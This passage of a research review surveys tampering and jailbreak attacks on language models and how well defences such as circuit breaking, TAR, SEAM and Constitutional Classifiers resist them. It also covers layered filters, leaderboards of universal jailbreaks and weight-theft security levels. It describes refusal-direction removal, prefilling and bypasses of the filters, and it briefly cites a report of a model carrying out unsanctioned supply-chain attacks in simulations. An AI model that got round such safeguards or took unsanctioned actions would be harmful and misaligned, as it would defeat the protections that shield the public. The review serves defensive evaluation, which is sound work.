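Circuit breaking, technically called representation rerouting, lowered the score by 0.44, almost to the level of guessing. The best prompt attack recovered 0.02, or about 5% of the loss, while the best tampering attack recovered 0.40, or about 91%. Someone who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

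The knowledge must still have been in the weights, because recovering it took so little training. In one attack, Che and colleagues made a single update using 64 harmless biology texts. This raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. (They describe all their fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. The single-step result does not depend on this.)

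TAR resisted tampering far better, giving back only 0.08 of the 0.42 it had removed. But the model could barely write. Che and colleagues combine the two effects in an unlearning score:

(dangerous knowledge lost − general ability lost) / (0.70 − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with written answers counting for half. The score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, for representation rerouting and (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09, for TAR. TAR's resistance was probably not just a side effect of this damage, since the model still answered 54% of general multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64% for the original. But few developers would release a chatbot that writes so badly.

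A smaller experiment used nine published versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight of them refuse harmful requests, and tampering attacks weakened the refusals of all eight. The ninth, trained to comply with everything, served as a comparison.

### How well one attack predicts another

Testing a model in 11 ways is useful only if the results differ. Suppose one attack raises the scores of three models by 2, 5 and 8 points, and a second raises them by 4, 10 and 16. The second gain is twice the first for each model, so one number per model describes both results. Principal component analysis finds such patterns in larger tables. Che and colleagues applied it to the gains from all 11 attacks on the 65 models, giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores. Three numbers per model reproduced 89% of the variation in the gains.

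The five prompt attacks were especially alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so a tester who has tried four of them would learn little from the fifth. Fine-tuning on biology differed most from the other attacks, so the tester would learn much more by adding it.

The 89% figure is less general than it seems, because 64 of the 65 models came from eight training runs on the same original model, and neighbouring versions from one run resemble each other. In the refusal experiment, three components explained 96% of the variation among nine models, but a high figure was likely because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways.

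Che and colleagues also argue that tampering tests can warn developers about prompt attacks nobody has thought of yet. Their evidence is that altering activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to prompt attacks. In addition, on 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

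They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose details only the team members from the institute knew. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker, but still clear for deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted how well the worst prompt attack would do raised its correlation with the actual outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83, so it explained about 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

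These results make tampering a useful extra test, but prompts did better on one model in the first comparison and five in the second. A few steps of fine-tuning do not include every change a prompt could make. All the models were versions of Llama 3 8B. The refusal experiment covered only nine models and found no reliable correlation between tampering and the ordinary prompt attacks. Most tampering attacks predicted little about results on a different biology test.

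The estimate can also be much too pessimistic. Fine-tuning raised the representation rerouting model to 0.66, but no prompt got it past 0.28. A developer has some reason to expect prompts to fail if fine-tuning can't recover a skill, but successful fine-tuning doesn't show how hard the skill would be to recover through prompts.

### Searching for the most damaging settings

*TamperBench* (2026) tests more kinds of model and puts more effort into each attack. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and the ninth alters the vectors for the input tokens.

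For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for a total of 7,560 runs. The researchers then reported

the maximum over s of H(s), subject to U(s) ≥ 0.9 U₀

where s is a combination of settings and H(s) is the harm score afterwards. U(s) is the attacked model's score on a general knowledge test, and U₀ is its score before the attack. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when answers to harmful requests are compliant, specific and convincing.

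Every model had at least one attack that raised its harm score above 0.74 within this limit. For 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to each harmful training example. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. The attack on input vectors did much less damage to the larger models.

#### Why the limit on lost ability matters

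Without the limit, the search can choose a model that complies with every request but retains very little knowledge. The most harmful-looking version of Qwen3 8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. The limit rules this version out by requiring a score above about 53%, and an attacker who wants competent help would also reject this version.

The limit compares each model only with itself, so it does not count damage a defence has already done. The published TAR model started at 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from TAR's failure to answer in the requested format, but it still scored only 24% with a judge that allowed for this. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, a small benefit for such a large loss. The limit is also imprecise for weak models. A fall of one tenth from 18% is 1.8 points, or about ten of the 560 questions, which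 could happen by chance.

#### Why the search matters

Testing a defence only against a weak attack can make it look much more effective than it is. The researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a mild fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, this tuning lowered the harm score after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher for every version of Booster they tried, tuned or not.

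The researchers also applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. None withstood all the attacks. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to 7–9% and still left them easy to misuse. These failures may partly reflect poor settings, since ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's source data damaged the model just as badly. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that 15 defences mainly stop the attacks they were designed against.

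CRL, a defence that trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless text apart, lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. The defence might therefore help a museum that fine-tunes a model on its own records, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the model's refusals.

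An earlier summary of *TamperBench* described Triplet as a leading defence. The later version drops this claim and concludes that current defences largely fail under a thorough search.

### Attacks that need no training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested attacks of this kind on three models:

- Qwen3.5 9B
- SafeLM 1.7B, whose safety training began in pretraining
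- Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructing safeguard, the same kind as SEAM

The researchers attacked each model by combining malicious standing instructions with a prefilled answer and, separately, by removing the refusal direction from its activations. The rate of harmful answers rose substantially. The safeguards were meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder, but neither attack used fine-tuning.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* gives figures for a similar experiment that includes the same small Llama model with SEAM. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in one test.

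| Model | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 15 | 30 | 68 | 80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SEAM | 5 | 14 | 38 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TAR | 4 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

With no attack, SEAM looks like the best safeguard for the larger model, but removing the refusal direction completely changes how the safeguards rank. Prefilling had little effect on the larger model, but the researchers used one fixed opening, and a more carefully chosen one might have worked better.

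The figures for removing the direction assume an attacker who keeps trying. On the larger model, the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version worked. An attacker limited to the one version that had done best on other requests would still have succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM, but only 6% against TAR. TAR again weakened the model, which scored 47.4% on general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

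The same paper also compares fine-tuning with direction removal. The comparison includes the paper's own defence, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning), which trains a model to stay safe after someone removes the direction.

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Success of fine-tuning (%) | Success of removing the direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
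| TAR and ART together | 43.0 | 67 |

ART helped against the attack it simulates but not against fine-tuning. Similarly, *TamperBench* found that ReFAT, which had resisted removal of the direction, gave no clear protection against fine-tuning. Combining defences seems more promising, because TAR and ART together resisted both attacks better than no defence. Even so, each attack still worked on at least 43% of requests.

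Against TAR, removing the direction succeeded 26% of the time in one table and 83% in the other, with the same model and test requests. The experiments used different settings, so results from a single version of a defended model are weak evidence about the defence in general.

### Small models and indirect measures of harm

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. *TamperBench* includes a limited test of two larger ones. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3 32B reached a harm score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Size alone evidently does not protect a model, though two models are too few to show a trend.

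The harm scores do not measure damage in the real world. Multiple-choice questions can show that a model can identify certain facts, but misusing them may also require equipment, materials and practical skill. The scores for refusal, like those in the earlier jailbreak-tuning study, do not show whether an answer is correct. They also combine whether a model complies with the quality of its answer. In *TamperBench*, chat versions of Llama scored higher after attack than versions without chat training because their harmful answers were better written, although both refused about equally often. Different measures also do not always agree. When tampering raised this harm score, the increase had a correlation of between 0.54 and 0.71 with the increases on three other safety tests.

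The researchers also tested each model alone, without filters, account checks or staff who might notice an attack. That setup is realistic for downloaded or stolen weights. If a hosted model does poorly, the whole service might still be safe, and the tests don't show whether its filters work.

### The case for testing every point before release

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test a model against changes to prompts, activations and weights before release. The results above support this, because models that scored well at one point often scored badly at another. Developers have not always done such tests. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

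Cost is a weak reason for a developer not to run these experiments. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, one automated search for a prompt ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times, while fine-tuning took only a few training steps. A thorough search over settings takes much more compute, but a developer who can afford to train a large model can probably afford that too.

The argument is less straightforward for models that stay behind an API. Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings to withstand several times the expected load. The comparison is reasonable if the tests show how much margin a model has. But a hosted model that fails them may still be hard to misuse through prompts, as the model defended with representation rerouting was, so failure alone does not seem a good reason to withhold it.

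A pass-or-fail test of refusals is also of little use if every open-weight model fails it. Developers would learn more by measuring how much effort an attack takes and how capable the model is afterwards. OpenAI measured capability after an attack when it tested gpt-oss before release. Effort can vary considerably even when a determined attacker eventually succeeds, as the difference between SEAM and TAR after a single attempt shows.

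Testing each point separately can still underestimate how often a combined attack succeeds. On the small Llama model with SEAM, prefilling succeeded 14% of the time and removing the refusal direction 38%, but the two together succeeded 61%. Six intervention points make 15 pairs, each with many settings, so a developer would have to start with the combinations that likely attackers could use.

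## Tests of filters and layered safeguards in deployed systems

Companies that host models usually add filters and account checks, so an attacker may have to bypass several safeguards to get one useful answer.

### How the filters work

An input filter can check a complete prompt, but most chatbots show an answer while the model is still producing it. An output filter that waited for the last token would either delay the reply or act after the user had seen it. A streaming filter instead updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

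Suppose a museum conservator asks an assistant about the arsenic in a green Victorian wallpaper, and the assistant answers in four sentences. The score, which estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, is 0.05 after the first sentence, then 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. These are all below the threshold of 0.5, so the whole answer appears. If the third sentence had started to explain how to extract the poison, the score might have jumped to 0.8, and the conservator would have seen little more than the first two sentences.

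*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters of both kinds that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Each filter is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to classify text. The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on every subject in the list. Other programs then translate them, reword them and disguise them using known jailbreaks. Anthropic also trains the filters on harmless text from contractors, as examples of ordinary use. To cover a new danger, the developer adds it to the list and generates more examples.

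Streaming makes the output filter harder to train. Each training text has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the filter has to score every partial version of it, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless sentence. Sharma and colleagues gradually switch to training on the highest score so far,

sₜ = max(z₁, …, zₜ)

where zₖ is the score after k tokens. The filter then does well on a harmful answer if the score rises at any point, so it does not have to treat the opening as dangerous. This also matches how the filter works in use, because one high score is enough to end an answer. The drawback is that one mistaken high score ends a harmless answer too.

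### Missed harm and wrongly blocked requests

A lower filter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Most alarms can be false because real attacks are rare, as with the audits of fine-tuning jobs. The table uses invented numbers for a service that receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The strict setting blocks 5% of harmless requests, the medium one 0.5% and the lenient one 0.05%.

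| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 500 | 13.8% |

At the medium setting, about 53 of every 54 blocked requests are harmless. A provider could not reasonably close an account over one blocked request, though it might investigate someone who triggers the filter every day.

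The harm from wrongly flagging a request depends on how the system then handles it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That would be a very high rate for refusals, but a user with a harmless request is much better off with a slightly worse answer than with none.

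### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

#### The 2025 system

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure that could be off by thousands of hours either way. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

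The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about any filter a company could use. The test did reveal a programming error outside the filters that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

An improved version was much more practical. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and could be due to chance. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

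People then broke a version of this system within a week. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a public demonstration that February in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants which answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses during the week, so they had some help that a real attacker would lack.

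#### The 2026 system

Further testing showed that separate input and output filters could both miss attacks that spread a request across harmless text, or that had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but used more compute, so they put a lighter filter in front of it. The lighter filter uses about a third as much compute and passes on roughly 10% of traffic, so together the two use about 43% (1/3 + 0.10) of the compute that the larger filter would use alone.

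In the final version, a probe on the model's activations checks traffic first, using very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate filter. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the filter. The table compares the four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws | Attack attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Traffic refused |
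|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found only one flaw in the final design. If that design had been as weak as the first, they would have expected to find 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the final design and the second and third could easily be due to chance.

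Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In their own table, the improvement is smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the two middle designs refused less often than the final one.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such results therefore depend heavily on who does the testing.

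Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model less useful. One disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49.0%. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

### How much effort an attack takes

Government testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. However, the time an expert took to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, and the second required a new method.

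This progress is uneven. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team (testers who play the attacker), reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to break on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to break, and others took around 5 hours. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so Davies credits the gains mainly to companies' work on safeguards.

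Attackers using prompt injection succeed about 50% of the time when they have ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. This widely quoted average comes from the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 7% per attempt. The average does not show differences between providers, and succeeding on one task is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

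In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), an independent comparison, shows how far providers differ. It used 1,500 jailbreaks built from publicly known techniques, 1,000 combined at random and 500 by experts, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these subjects. The dollar figures, including the lower bound from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are estimates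 of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 from experts | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The zeros are good evidence of protection against an attacker who tries well-known methods, but they do not rule out a working combination of those methods. If 0.3% of the possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including the institute's automated technique, so their results do not establish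 coverage.

### What companies put in place

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved organisations. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both because researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

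Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter, added before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming work. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had deliberately set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it thinks the bypass only let through requests within that margin. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it does not measure resistance to attackers who look for another.

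The biology filter, by contrast, became less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company began with a very broad filter so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier, then rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports about 85% fewer blocks. The filter still stops work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so the conservator's question about arsenic might trigger it.

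By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its account of the models' tests and safeguards, listed the same biology safeguards. Anthropic let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but kept a wide safety margin for other hacking tasks because the model had become more capable. In November, it kept the two versions and described separate verification programmes for life science and cybersecurity researchers in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

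OpenAI also uses different filters for different dangers. Cunningham and colleagues describe its biology filter, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second classifier, which needs more compute, examines them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions filters meant to block unauthorised hacking. The table also includes two defences against prompt injection that were described in the earlier section on prompts.

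| Company | Safeguard | Where it acts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training to refuse | Weights | Dangerous requests |
| Anthropic | Filters on requests and answers | Prompts and outputs | Hacking, biological weapons |
| Anthropic | Later review of patterns of use | Accounts | Misuse that the filters missed |
| Anthropic | Verification before access to Mythos | Accounts | Hacking, biological weapons |
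| OpenAI | Topic classifier, then a closer check | Text of the conversation | Biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Hacking filters | Text and actions | Unauthorised hacking |
| OpenAI | Training against GPT-Red | Weights | Prompt injection |
| Google | Separate defences around Gemini | Prompts | Prompt injection |

Verification limits who can reach the six intervention points, while everything else in the table makes at least one of them harder to attack. It lets approved biologists and security staff do work that the filters would otherwise block, but it offers no protection if an approved customer misuses the model or has their password stolen.

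Outsiders have tested only some of these safeguards. The outside evidence on Fable 5 includes the Amazon bypass and the results of Timm and colleagues. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the filters from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. These results do not automatically apply to versions 5.1 and 5.2. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra with the hacking filters off to see what the model would attempt, so those tests don't show how well the filters work.

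### Whether layers multiply

Companies defend this arrangement by comparing it to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose safety training fails against 10% of attacks, the input filter against 5% and the output filter against 5%. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025

of cases, or one in 4,000.

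Now suppose that 2% of attacks use a rare language in which the model is fluent, but which safety training hardly covered and neither filter can read. All three layers fail on those attacks. To keep the overall failure rates at 10%, 5% and 5%, let the layers fail independently on the remaining attacks at rates of 8.2%, 3.1% and 3.1%. The combined failure rate is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 × 0.031 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0201

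or about one in 50, which is 80 times the first estimate. Tests of each layer on its own would give the same results in both cases. An attacker who discovers the language would also use it every time, and would then nearly always succeed.

The example is invented, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it knows a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not. Help Net Security also reports tests in which layered protections failed against prompts that targeted each filter in turn.

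Multiplying the rates does give the right answer if each rate is measured on attacks that have already got past the earlier layers. Sharma and colleagues did almost this, using a sample of prompts from their reward programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters, so the output filter let through a quarter of the attacks that had passed the other layers. These figures suggest that the filters added much more protection than safety training did, at least against prompts that people had written to get past filters.

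Another argument in the same paper also relies on independence. If a weapons project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present this calculation only as an illustration. It would not hold for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, who could use the same method at every step.

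Layers that work differently are less likely to share a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate filter agreed less closely than those of two separate filters, and that combining the probe with a filter stopped more attacks. But the probe and filter were trained on similar data, so both could miss a danger that the constitution left out.

### Copies that someone else runs

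One weakness that all these filters share is that they run on the provider's computers. In a simplified form, a hosted service calculates

answer = F₂(M(F₁(x)))

where x is the request, F₁ the input filter, M the model and F₂ the output filter. A file of weights contains only M. Someone with a copy can leave out F₁ and F₂ without having to defeat them. The same is true of probes, account checks, reviews of past use and the switch to a weaker model.

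Once weights are published, the provider also cannot fix a weakness in the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic could change the filter for every Fable 5 user within weeks of the Amazon report. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well-defended hosted models.

Strong filters on hosted models can still give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. The institute estimated in late 2025 that closed models were between four and eight months ahead of open ones.

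That time is shorter if someone steals the weights. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. A thief would have the models with roughly the same safeguards missing. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so stealing Fable's weights would presumably give the thief the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved customers.

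## Assessments and incident reports on stolen, copied and released weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can run the model without the host's filters, account checks or API limits. The only remaining protection is whatever training put into the weights or kept out of them.

A theft can also make the original service easier to attack. Someone with the weights can calculate which prompts get past the model's safety training and then try them on the hosted version, where only checks outside the model could still block them.

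Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, a US research institute, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent per thousand, $78 million would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), but this is much easier to steal than the weights and may be possible to work out from them.

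At least one leading model had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and RAND says there was arguably a second. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases the files apparently came from people with authorised access, not hackers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal or imitate a model's weights, in nine categories.

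| Category | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less well-protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training another model on the model's answers |
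| Access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Attackers have used most of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. The experts helped estimate how feasible each method was for each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each security level is the protection a company needs against the group with the same number. The last column of the next table gives one suitable measure for each level, but RAND's lists are much longer.

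| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | up to $1,000 | Installing software updates promptly |
| 2 | A lone professional | up to $10,000 | Asking for a second proof of identity at login |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | up to $1 million | Letting staff use the weights only through interfaces that resist copying |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | up to $10 million | Checking suppliers' equipment and code strictly |
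| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the strongest agencies | up to $1 billion | Keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection |

RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the first three groups of attackers but feasible for states, so a company could fully meet level three and still have no defence against those eight.

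The feasibility scores are for a single operation against an average technology company, but a state can try many times. If each operation had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 operations would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Each security level is defined by the attacker it should stop and that attacker's resources, details that many claims about AI defences omit. But the levels are based on expert judgement, not on tests in which teams attacked systems built to each level. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states, so levels four and five have the least support. RAND thinks it may have underestimated states, because most of their operations never become public.

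### A draft standard for level five

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what level five might require. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to this first draft. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing.

The draft puts the development and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only code the company has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Critical operations need approval from two people.

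The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the enclave can send out at most 1 million bits a second. Copying the whole model would take

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds

or about 185 days, although the same link could carry roughly 125,000 characters of text every second. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 46 days. The limit does not stop the theft by itself, but it gives the company weeks in which to notice.

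These measures would change how a company works. Training a model across several sites requires moving large amounts of data between them, and the draft would allow this only on encrypted physical media. A network without outside connections would also work better for staff than for customers, because a public chatbot has to exchange messages with the outside world. Anyone selling access to a model today would therefore need a compromise. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do its research, and they expect such work to become worth more than selling access.

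No company could adopt the whole standard now. The draft is meant to make level five possible by 2028 or 2029, and it starts with the measures that take years to prepare. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and their makers do not promise security against physical attacks on the hardware.

Even an excellent enclave would not protect the methods used to build the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways to steal such methods and propose five separate security levels for them. An insight can fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data would do little to prevent its theft. A rival with enough computing power could use a stolen insight to train a strong model without the original weights.

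### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter for the rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). At that level, a company should be able to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

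Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

Anthropic's objection has some force, because an outside reviewer can overlook strengths as well as weaknesses. But the company's own August risk report supports the reviewer's assessment. As Faisal describes it, the report says Anthropic's current safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws. It adds that no leading developer is secure against them. RAND's third group of attackers includes disgruntled employees, so a company whose safeguards aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders could well fall just short of level three. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner and consists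 mainly of the unnamed sources and Rosen's statement.

Many outlets repeated the story within two days. They add little because they all draw on the same article, and details vary. For example, Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* puts the companies "below" level three in the summary and "at or below" it in the text. Mehta does report one useful point from Rosen, that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow model development.

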